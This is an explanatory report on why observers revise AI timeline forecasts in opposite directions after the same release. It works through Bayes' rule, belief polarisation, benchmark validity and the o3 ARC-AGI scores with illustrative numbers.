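# Why observers update in opposite directions from the same AI release

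## How a new AI result should change a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, usually that of human experts. People sometimes revise their timelines in opposite directions after the same result. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that AI's sudden strength in mathematics had helped change his mind. Earlier in the year, he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes on the same advances, saw "very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

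Two observers who update in opposite directions from the same AI release may both have reasoned well, and may have started from fairly similar expectations. Elementary probability theory helps show what their disagreement consists of.

### Two hypotheses and Bayes' rule

Here, the *short-timeline hypothesis* is that AI matching the best human experts in every field will exist by the end of 2030, and the *long-timeline hypothesis* is that it won't. Exactly one of the two is true, so someone who assigns the first a probability of 80% must assign the second 20%.

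Many public arguments use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as a human in every area. OpenAI's charter defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company has elsewhere described it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, that the first definition contains a value judgement and that nobody has made the second measurable. Two people who define AGI differently can disagree about it even if they expect the same future, which is a good reason to agree on the date and the standard first.

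A *prior* is the probability that an observer gives a hypothesis before seeing the result. A *likelihood* is how probable the result is if a given hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis has its own likelihood, and the *likelihood ratio* is the likelihood under the short-timeline hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the long-timeline hypothesis. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines these most simply when it uses odds:

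posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

With S for the short-timeline hypothesis, L for the long-timeline hypothesis and E for the evidence, the same rule reads:

P(S|E) / P(L|E) = [P(E|S) / P(E|L)] × [P(S) / P(L)]

Odds are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. A probability of 80% means odds of 4:1, and 10% means odds of 1:9.

Suppose Anna gives the short-timeline hypothesis an 80% probability and Ben gives it 10%, and a new model is about to take a hard test. They agree that the model has a 60% chance of passing if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for a pass (60% / 20%) and 1/2 for a fail (40% / 80%).

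| | Prior | After a pass (ratio 3) | After a fail (ratio 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% (4:1) | 92% (12:1) | 67% (2:1) |
| Ben | 10% (1:9) | 25% (1:3) | 5% (1:18) |

After a pass, Ben's forecast rises by 15 percentage points and Anna's by only 12, although Ben remains far more doubtful. Ben had given a pass a 24% chance and Anna had given it 52%, so the result surprised Ben more. The pass triples the odds for both of them, so Anna's odds remain 36 times Ben's. If a second and third pass were equally strong and each added new evidence, Ben's forecast would rise to 50% and then 75%. Anna's would reach 99% after the third.

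How much a result should change a forecast depends on how strongly each competing view predicted it, and how fast or impressive the result looks is a poor guide to that. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives an example in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Greenblatt calculated that this length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. But Greenblatt had also seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, enough to reach eight-hour tasks by that August, and this did not happen. In Redwood Research's copy of the post, Greenblatt concludes that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 now involve a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough.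 Progress in 2025 was faster than the historical trend but still counted as evidence against the very shortest timelines, because they had predicted even faster progress.

### Why the ratio alone fixes the direction

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the short-timeline hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it where it was. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, build their account of disagreement on this property. The prior affects how far an observer moves and has no effect on which way. A little algebra on Bayes' rule makes this visible:

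P(S|E) − P(S) = P(S) × P(L) × [P(E|S) − P(E|L)] / P(E)

The left side is the change in the observer's forecast. On the right, P(S), P(L) and P(E) are all positive for anyone who is not already certain, so the sign of the change depends only on the two likelihoods in the bracket.

Two people who use the same likelihoods cannot move in opposite directions, however far apart they start. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier conference paper by Jern, Chang and Kemp, proves this in one line. Because the likelihoods are the same, multiplying one person's bracket by the other's gives a square, which is never negative. Anna, at 80%, and Ben, at 10%, must both raise their forecasts after a pass and lower them after a fail. The same would be true if they had started at 99.9% and 0.1%, though neither forecast would have moved much.

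If two people share the same likelihoods, a result also can't move their forecasts toward each other from opposite directions. It can't lower Anna's from 80% to 70% while raising Ben's from 10% to 20%, though many people would regard that as reasonable. Jern and colleagues point out that psychologists have tended to treat this kind of convergence as sometimes rational and the opposite, divergence, as always irrational. Shared likelihoods rule out divergence too, and either pattern can be rational when likelihoods differ.

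Now suppose Anna and Ben both give the short-timeline hypothesis a 50% probability. Anna thinks the result is three times as probable if timelines are short as if they are long, and Ben thinks the reverse. After seeing the result, Anna goes to 75% and Ben to 25%. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, and they disagree only because they used different likelihood ratios. Those ratios can depend on a background assumption, such as whether the test measures general ability.

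All of this assumes that both observers have the same evidence, but with AI results they may not. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and much of the discussion concerned its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar game worlds without explaining the rules. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), OpenAI showed 99.9% with its own harness, which links the model's reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long runs. An observer who updates on "Astra scored 62.7%" and one who updates on "Astra scored 99.9%" are applying Bayes' rule to different statements.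 An adequate *evidence statement* therefore gives the score together with the cost and the conditions.

### Four differences that are easy to confuse

Commentators often describe any disagreement after an AI release as people "updating in opposite directions". Usually something less dramatic has happened.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. These numbers don't show how either man updated after any particular result. The gap is also smaller than it sounds, since a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move someone from 20% to 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is compatible with a 20%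 chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, but that median shouldn't be compared with Kokotajlo's percentage because they answer different questions.

Anna's 12-point update and Ben's 15-point update go in the same direction, which Jern and colleagues call *parallel updating*. The amounts differ because the observers' priors differ, or because their likelihood ratios differ but lie on the same side of 1. Something like this happened at the AI Futures Project in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier in response. The forecasts were for roughly the point at which a company would rather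 rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Afterwards all of them thought it likely to arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They are colleagues who publish forecasts together, so their agreement on what the estimate meant is not strong evidence that outsiders would read it the same way.

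**No update by one side.** When OpenAI released a large set of AI-produced mathematical results in October 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the company had not disclosed its procedure, its failure rate, or anything about how it had trained the model. He wrote that the system might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or a clever use of proof-checking software and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever", and concluded that "we can tell almost nothing" from the initial report. That amounts to a likelihood ratio close to 1, which an observer can assign while admiring the mathematics and holding any prior. Compared with someone like Patel, who updated a lot, an observer who doesn't update can easily look like one who updated in the opposite direction.

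**Opposite updating.** Here one observer's probability for a hypothesis rises and the other's falls after the same result. Jern and colleagues call it *contrary updating* and define it by a product. With A and B for the two observers, H for the hypothesis and D for the data, it occurs when:

[P_A(H|D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H|D) − P_B(H)] < 0

Each bracket is one person's change in probability. When Anna and Ben both started at 50%, their changes were +0.25 and −0.25. The product was −0.0625, which is negative, so they updated in opposite directions. When they shared a ratio of 3, their changes were about +0.12 and +0.15. The product was positive, so they updated in parallel. If one person does not move, the product is zero and the updates are neither parallel nor opposite.

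Applying the definition requires four numbers, a before and an after from each of two people on the same hypothesis, and people reacting in public seldom provide them. The reactions to Astra were typical. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI was proof of AGI. These statements address whether AGI has arrived, and a person can think it hasn't while moving sharply towards shorter timelines. François Chollet, who created the test, seems to have done so. His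 organisation stated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, but Pixel Magazine reported that Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward.

The pair at the start of this section has the same gap. Patel gives both an earlier and a later forecast, but Ord gives none in the passage that Patel quotes, so Ord's probability may have fallen, stayed level or even risen a little. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a closer match for Patel, a senior staff member at an AI company who moved towards longer timelines over the course of 2025. Models trained to reason had become much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but the improvement had not carried over to tasks like booking a flight. Patel shortened his timeline after seeing AI excel in a domain with checkable answers, while the staff member lengthened theirs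 after seeing that such excellence had not spread. Even these two did not strictly update in opposite directions from the same release, because they were reacting to different models about a year apart.

### What to argue about

If Anna and Ben both start at 50% and move to 75% and 25% after the same result, debating their starting points won't resolve their disagreement. Even if Ben had started at 10% and Anna had persuaded him that 40% was more sensible, he would still lower his forecast after the next such result. It would be more productive for them to discuss how probable the result was if expert-level AI exists by the end of 2030, and how probable it was if no such AI exists by then.

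Patel's reply to Ord is an argument of this type. He concedes that progress has leaned heavily towards the parts of mathematics where answers are easy to verify. But he draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's observation, because AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without the ability to ask powerful questions. The two agree on what the systems have done and what they have yet to show. They disagree only about how much the missing ability matters for AI research, and discussing anyone's forecast from last January would not settle that.

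Two people with priors of 92% and 25% will make different plans even if they interpret the latest result identically. They would do better to discuss the older evidence that put them so far apart than the new result.

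## How an unstated assumption reverses what a result means

When Anna and Ben both start at 50% and the same result moves Anna to 75% and Ben to 25%, each has used a likelihood ratio that the other would reject. Such ratios usually depend on a *background assumption*, a belief that affects what the result means but isn't about the timeline hypothesis itself. People often leave these assumptions unstated because they seem too obvious.

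Jern and colleagues illustrate this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators look at the board, and both see that white has the stronger position. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other, who thinks Smith is playing black, concludes that Jones is. They already agree about the position, so studying it further wouldn't settle their disagreement. Someone would have to tell them who is playing which colour.

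In a medical example from the same paper, Dr A gives Disease 1 a 60% probability and Dr B gives it 40%, with Disease 2 as the only alternative. A test shows high cholesterol, and both doctors become more confident in their original diagnosis. Different priors about the disease can't explain this on their own, but different beliefs about the patient's blood sugar can. High cholesterol might be most probable in patients who have either Disease 1 with low blood sugar or Disease 2 with high blood sugar. The test would then support Disease 1 if Dr A thinks the patient's blood sugar is low, and Disease 2 if Dr B thinks it is high.

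### When opposite updating is possible

Jern and colleagues used Bayesian networks to find the general rule. In these diagrams, an arrow from X to Y means that the probability of Y depends directly on X. A variable with no arrow pointing to it is a *root*. The two people in the analysis may give the roots different starting probabilities, but they must agree on all the arrows and every conditional probability, because people who disagree about how the variables are related can reach any conclusion from the same evidence.

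Here H is the hypothesis, D is the data and V is a third variable. The examples apply the networks to AI forecasts.

| Network | AI example | Opposite updating |
|---|---|---|
| H → D | Only the timeline affects how probable the score is | Impossible |
| V → H → D | The supply of chips affects the timeline, and affects the score in no other way | Impossible |
| H → V → D | The timeline affects how good current methods are, and only the methods affect the score | Impossible |
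| H → D ← V | The timeline and the benchmark's weaknesses both affect the score | Possible |
| H ← V → D | The arrival date of expert-level AI settles the hypothesis and affects the pace of progress | Possible, unless V has only two values |
| H ← V → D, and H → D | A general outlook on technology affects both the forecast and what each timeline would look like | Possible |

An arrow from a timeline to a score means that the probability of the score depends on whether the world is on course for expert-level AI by 2030. It doesn't mean that the future causes the present.

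Opposite updating is impossible in networks where every path from a root to the data runs through the hypothesis. The proof adds a variable for who is reasoning, which sets the root probabilities for that person. If this variable can affect the data only through the hypothesis, then once the hypothesis is fixed, the probability of the data doesn't depend on who is reasoning. Both people therefore have the same likelihoods and the same likelihood ratio. Opposite updating is also impossible if the data have no bearing on the hypothesis for either person, because both ratios are then exactly 1. These two conditions apply to networks of any size. Jern and colleagues conjecture that every other network allows opposite updating for some choice of probabilities.

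They also checked whether opposite updating requires carefully chosen probabilities. For each network that allows it, they ran two simulations of 20,000 trials with probabilities drawn at random. The two simulated people moved further apart, in opposite directions, in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, so divergence doesn't require carefully chosen ones. These percentages are a poor guide to how common reasoned divergence is in real disputes, because people don't pick their beliefs at random.

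In 1991, the psychologist Scott Plous published an experiment that may fit the network in which a general outlook affects everything. He gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power identical descriptions of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became surer that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect occasional breakdowns even in a safe plant and count the containment as a success, while opponents may think that a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. They claim only that the study can't rule out that participants reasoned this way.

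### A record score at very high cost

Suppose a new AI system sets a record on a benchmark, at a very high cost per task. The background assumption is whether the benchmark measures general ability or yields to expensive search, meaning that a system can do well by generating huge numbers of possible answers and selecting among them. These invented figures give the probability of a record at very high cost in each case:

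| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark measures general ability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Benchmark yields to expensive search | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the benchmark measures general ability, so a record is a real advance. Such advances are more likely if expert-level AI is only a few years away.

The bottom row favours long timelines because the record was expensive. If search can beat the benchmark, a company can buy a record whether or not expert-level AI is close. But if it is close, systems are probably already fairly efficient at unfamiliar problems, so a record would often be cheap, unlike this one. If the field still lacks general methods, heavy spending is the main route to a record. These figures are disputable, since a company close to expert-level AI might have far more money and little reason to economise, which would raise the 0.2.

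Anna and Ben both give the short-timeline hypothesis 50%, and they accept all four figures. Anna puts the chance that the benchmark measures general ability at 80%, and Ben puts it at 20%. Both think this chance is the same under short and long timelines. For Anna, the probability of the result is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 under short timelines and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24 under long timelines. Ben does the same calculation with the weights 0.8 and 0.2 swapped.

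| | Chance that it measures ability | Likelihood if short | Likelihood if long | Ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 0.52 | 0.24 | 2.17 | 50% → 68% |
| Ben | 20% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 50% → 44% |

If m is the probability that the benchmark measures general ability, the ratio is (0.2 + 0.4m) / (0.4 − 0.2m), which equals 1 when m is 1/3. Observers should move towards short timelines if they put m above 1/3 and towards long timelines if they put it below. Two observers who put m at 40% and 30% would therefore update in opposite directions, although only slightly, and would probably be surprised to learn that they disagreed.

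Anna and Ben would agree if they could settle what the benchmark measures, perhaps by giving the same system new problems on a much smaller budget. Both started at 50%, so both would move to 75% if the benchmark measures general ability (a likelihood ratio of 3) or to 33% if it can be solved by search (a ratio of 0.5).

Thinking that a benchmark is weak isn't enough to reverse an update. Suppose a costly record were equally probable under short and long timelines whenever search can beat the benchmark, so that both figures in the bottom row were 0.4. Ben's ratio would then be 1.22, and he would still move towards short timelines, though less than Anna. A sceptic who calls a benchmark worthless has a reason for a ratio close to 1. To justify moving towards long timelines, the sceptic also has to explain why the result was more probable if timelines are long.

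The same figures can also move people's estimates closer together. Someone who starts at 80% and doubts the benchmark as much as Ben does would fall to 76%, while someone who starts at 10% and trusts it as much as Anna does would rise to 19%.

How Ben's forecast changes after several such results depends on whether he has fresh doubts about the benchmark each time. The record makes both observers slightly more confident that the benchmark measures ability, taking Anna from 80% to 84% and Ben from 20% to 25%. If the same benchmark produced three more results like it, and each was independent evidence given the timeline and what the benchmark measures, Ben's forecast would go from 44% to 43%, then 48%, then 57%. It would eventually rise because each result was most likely if timelines were short and the benchmark was good. But if the four results came from four different benchmarks, and Ben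 had fresh doubts about each one, his forecast would fall to 27%. AI developers regularly move on to new benchmarks as the old ones become too easy, so the second case may be more realistic.

### What a likelihood averages over

Anna and Ben agree on every figure in the first table and differ only over how probable it is that the benchmark measures general ability. That probability is a prior about the benchmark, not about timelines. Because of it, they assign different likelihoods to the same result under the same hypothesis, 0.52 for Anna and 0.28 for Ben, so they might say that they disagree about likelihoods.

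This happens because the short-timeline hypothesis is broad and doesn't by itself fix the probability of any particular score. With M for "the benchmark measures general ability", its likelihood is an average:

P(E|S) = P(E|S, M) × P(M|S) + P(E|S, not M) × P(not M|S)

A disagreement about likelihoods for a broad hypothesis is therefore partly a disagreement about priors on other matters. But two people might agree about the benchmark and still dispute the 0.2 in the bottom row because they have different ideas about how a company close to expert-level AI would spend its money. That disagreement could be broken down further, though in practice people stop long before they have identified every assumption. Even a partial breakdown is useful, because it is much easier to investigate what a benchmark measures than what will exist in 2030.

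The average also runs over different versions of the timeline hypothesis itself. Suppose Anna and Ben agree how probable a year of steady, moderate progress is for each possible arrival date of expert-level AI, and differ only over the dates:

| Arrival date | Probability of moderate progress | Anna's prior | Ben's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 0.1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2029–30 | 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
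| 2031–40 | 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| After 2040 or never | 0.1 | 10% | 40% |

Anna and Ben both start with a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. After the year of moderate progress, Anna falls to 30% and Ben rises to 70%, though neither distrusts the evidence or disputes a benchmark. Most of the probability Anna gave to arrival by 2030 was on very early dates, which required faster progress. Most of the probability Ben gave to later arrival was on very late dates, which required slower progress. Greenblatt's reaction to the progress of 2025 partly resembled Anna's reasoning.

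### Which assumption takes the blame

Philosophers of science call a related difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A theory rarely predicts an observation without auxiliary hypotheses about instruments, conditions and outside influences. When the prediction fails, we can deduce that the theory or at least one of these hypotheses is false, but not which.

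Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, uses probabilities to judge whether a failed prediction should count against a theory or against an assumption used alongside it. His main case is the moon's motion, which appeared to be speeding up over the centuries. Laplace had seemed to explain this with Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in the calculation and the theory no longer matched the observations. The prediction also assumed that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 90% and this assumption 60%. He also estimated that only about 2% of the probability given to rival theories belonged to ones that could explain the observations without giving up the assumption.

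With these figures, the failed prediction lowers the probability of Newton's theory only from 90% to 89.7%, while the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 60% to 0.3%. The theory loses so little because nearly all of its rivals also failed to account for the moon's motion, not because astronomers were so sure of it. If the theory starts at 60% and the auxiliary hypothesis at 90%, the theory still falls only to 56%, while the auxiliary hypothesis drops to 7%.

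The philosopher Michael Strevens instead isolates the effect of learning only that the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis aren't both true. In Dorling's example, this alone would leave Newton's theory at 78% and the auxiliary hypothesis at 13%. On Strevens's account, the starting probabilities determine which of the two loses more probability. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two accounts and favors Dorling's. Dorling's is also more useful for AI forecasts because it factors in how well the rival view predicted what happened.

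Dorling's figures are guesses about what nineteenth-century astronomers believed, and not everyone finds them persuasive as history. Hartmann (2024) doubts that the philosopher Imre Lakatos would have been impressed, and recalls that Deborah Mayo nicknamed the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem". Dorling replies that the pattern holds even when the numbers change a lot. That seems right for the moon, but he adds that the pattern often fails in the social sciences, where it is easy to find rival theories that predict the result contradicting the theory being tested. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. Most rival theories predicted that they would rise, so when they did, the result counted against Marx's theory and not only against an auxiliary hypothesis.

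Timeline disputes look more like the Marx case. Suppose someone with short timelines predicts that a record-setting model will soon do most office work, and it doesn't. They can blame the assumption that high scores bring practical reliability, and they may be right. But people with long timelines expected this failure, so it should also lower confidence in short timelines. The same applies to someone with long timelines who predicted that a benchmark would go unbeaten for ten years and, after a model beats it, decides it was never a good test.

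### When the evidence is somebody's claim

Observers also have to decide how far to trust whoever reports a result. In chapter 5 of *Probability Theory* (2003), in a section called *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes considers a reported experiment in which a woman correctly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards. That is nearly 26 standard deviations above the score expected by chance, about 7,420. If luck and telepathy were the only explanations, telepathy would be practically certain. But someone might have kept poor records, left out the bad days or cheated. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. He considers each more plausible in advance than telepathy, so a more astonishing score makes him more confident that deception explains it.

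Stults (2009), in *converging and diverging views*, reprints the next part of the chapter, where Jaynes discusses public controversies. Jaynes points out that new information doesn't always bring a believer and a doubter closer together, though one might expect favourable evidence to raise the doubter's belief and barely change the believer's. Two people can move further apart even when they agree on the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 takes them from 50% and 10% to 75% and 25%, so the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50. Distrust can widen the gap further, since people usually don't observe an event themselves and have only someone's claim that it happened. Jaynes thought that scientists reach agreement quickly because they trust each other's reports, and that this trust is missing in politics.

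Jaynes overstates one point when he writes that evidence meant to convince people of telepathy "has the opposite effect on our state of belief". In his own model, the evidence makes deception far more likely, but it makes telepathy more likely too. His prior for telepathy was about 1 in 10 billion. If the prior for deception were 1 in 1,000, the report would raise the probability of telepathy to roughly 1 in 10 million, which is still negligible but a thousand times higher than before. A commenter on Stults's post objected similarly that even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to assert something if it is true. Distrust of an AI company's announcement can therefore justify ignoring it, but can justify updating against the claim only if the company was more likely to make the announcement if the claim was false than if it was true.

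Observers can update in opposite directions much more easily when they see two conflicting reports. *Polarization and Disagreement* (Henderson, 2026) describes Henderson's earlier work with Alexander Gebharter, which found that people can polarise even if they start with the same attitude to the hypothesis and differ only about how reliable their sources are. Suppose a company announces that its record reflects general skill, and an outside tester reports that it reflects narrow training. After reading both, someone who trusts the company more may move towards short timelines, while someone who trusts the tester more may move towards long ones. This can happen even if neither of them treats either report as evidence against what it claims.

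### Two camps and their benchmarks

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers want it to measure. It is Anna and Ben's main disagreement, and it also divides two well-known groups of writers on AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI systems automating AI research, after which progress accelerates rapidly. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. Both appeared in April 2025.

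Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two groups, describes the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing benchmarks have poor construct validity, so an AI system might fix the software problems in SWE-Bench, a widely used coding benchmark, better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect humans to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors agree that the gap between scores and usefulness is important but think it is smaller. They treat some benchmarks, including the research and software tasks in RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

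Neither group thinks the benchmarks are perfect or meaningless, and they disagree less than Anna and Ben do. Their disagreement could still put them on opposite sides of a threshold like one third. Both groups also agreed that AI systems would probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so seeing this happen on schedule shouldn't change either group's views much. How much they update would depend more on whether it happened early, what it cost, and whether practical ability followed.

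### Can a breakthrough be neutral?

Narayanan and Kapoor take a stronger position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their original essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but they think neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. They expect slow change because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly, however fast the technology improves. In this report's terms, they give almost any release a likelihood ratio close to 1.

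Narayanan and Kapoor could have welcomed the readers who moved toward their view after GPT-5, but they turned that support down. Their position is at least consistent. Before a result is known, an observer's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold afterward, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Someone who would become more confident in the thesis after a disappointment must therefore become less confident after a success.

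They are less convincing when they question the reliability of people's evidence because a single product changes their minds. One release can reasonably change a forecast a lot if the forecast included a definite prediction about that release.

Whether a release is neutral also depends on the hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is mainly about how quickly AI changes society. If that speed depends almost entirely on how people and institutions adopt AI, a new model's score has little bearing on it, and a ratio near 1 is reasonable. But the short-timeline hypothesis requires only that such AI *exists* by the end of 2030, even if few people have adopted it, so a large advance in ability bears on it directly. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that such AI can't be built in the laboratory alone because building it requires feedback from real-world use. A laboratory result would then be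 weaker evidence, but this is another background assumption that others could reject.

Even for their own thesis, complete neutrality is hard to reconcile with what they say elsewhere. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve AI systems. They also say their claims will come under much greater stress once AI agents become capable enough for transformative real-world effects. If either development would count against the thesis, a release that makes that development more likely must normally count slightly against the thesis too.

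Suppose someone is 90% confident in the thesis, would drop to 60% if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, and thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening. A release that raised that chance to 11%, and had no other bearing on the thesis, would lower their confidence to 89.7%, which is fair to call neutral. A result that raised the chance from 10% to 20% would lower their confidence to 87%, and several results like that would add up. Most benchmark records probably have an effect closer to the smaller one. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own progress is harder to dismiss, because it concerns recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept would count against the thesis.

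## The o3 score on ARC-AGI: breakthrough or brute force

Anna and Ben's case, a record set at very high cost, closely resembles a real one. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and ARC Prize published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a test that earlier language models had done very poorly on. Some people concluded that AI could now handle unfamiliar problems, while others pointed to the amount of computation used to get those scores.

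### What ARC Prize measured

François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task, so memorised answers shouldn't help much.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote, reports two main results for o3 on 100 unpublished tasks. The model scored 75.7% with six samples, or separate attempts to reason towards an answer, per task. With 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached 5% in 2024.

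The comparison with GPT-4o makes the jump look bigger than it was, because OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had already reached about 32%. Chollet's post also mentions that simple enumeration of possible programs had scored up to 50% years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could now score 81% on a separate private set. A specialised system using little compute could therefore come close to o3 on this kind of puzzle. Neither the program search nor the ensemble could write essays or code, which is partly why o3 attracted so much more attention.

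OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public ARC training tasks. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped. Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, called that the key missing test and noted that Chollet had publicly agreed its results would have been the best data to present. He also complained that OpenAI's live presentation left many viewers thinking o3 had taken the test without practice, as a person would.

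### Three prices for the same run

o3 wasn't on sale in December 2024, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost. It counted the tokens (pieces of text) that o3 had generated and borrowed a price per token. The estimate has changed twice since then, although the run itself hasn't.

| Date of estimate | Basis | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC Prize's first estimate | $20 | about $3,000 |
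| March 2025 | Price of o1-pro | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | Price of o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

The $30,000 figure comes from Ord (2025), who posted it on X on 2 April. ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the cheaper run tenfold, and Ord assumed the estimate for the expensive run had risen by the same factor. The assumption was reasonable at the time, but $30,000 is more than six times ARC Prize's current figure. That figure applies a later product's price of $80 per million tokens to a system OpenAI never sold, so it isn't the true cost either.

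On the chart revised with the March prices, o3 was barely above the trend for o1, as if OpenAI had mostly bought a higher score by spending more. Ord wrote that he was "less impressed" than before by the step from o1 to o3. The latest estimate for the six-sample run is close to the original $20, so most of the reason for his change of mind is gone.

Ord also described the larger run in terms that don't depend on prices. Each of the 1,024 attempts at a task filled about 137 pages, for a total of roughly 43 million words per task, which is about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He added that his ten-year-old could solve one of these puzzles in about four minutes. Evidence stated in samples and tokens will stay correct after the next price revision, but a dollar figure may not.

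### Two readings of one post

Chollet's post supports both sides. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and argued that no amount of extra compute would have let GPT-4 achieve it. In his account, older language models store a huge number of small programs and fetch the one that fits the prompt, so they fail when a task needs a new program. o3 seemed to assemble a new program for each task by searching through possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which were promising. Chollet presented this as speculation, because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. He also expected costs to fall sharply and advised readers to plan for these abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

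A sceptic could quote the same post. Chollet wrote that the search had to explore an enormous number of paths, while a person would do a task for about $5. Even with high compute, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, which he considered straightforward for humans. He did not think o3 was AGI, and he predicted that it might score under 30% on the next test, ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training.

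The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus called the best results truly impressive but the system "insanely expensive". He argued that passing ARC might be necessary for AGI but was certainly not sufficient. He suspected that o3 worked best where a developer could generate many practice problems in advance, and he saw no sign that OpenAI had solved the old problem of generalising beyond the training data. He also complained that fans were quoting Chollet's praise and leaving out the caveats.

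The enthusiasm about o3's score was often informal. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* joked that of course OpenAI had to announce AGI on the day his vacation started. The people who replied to Ord's first thread made the more substantial argument that the high cost didn't matter because prices would soon fall.

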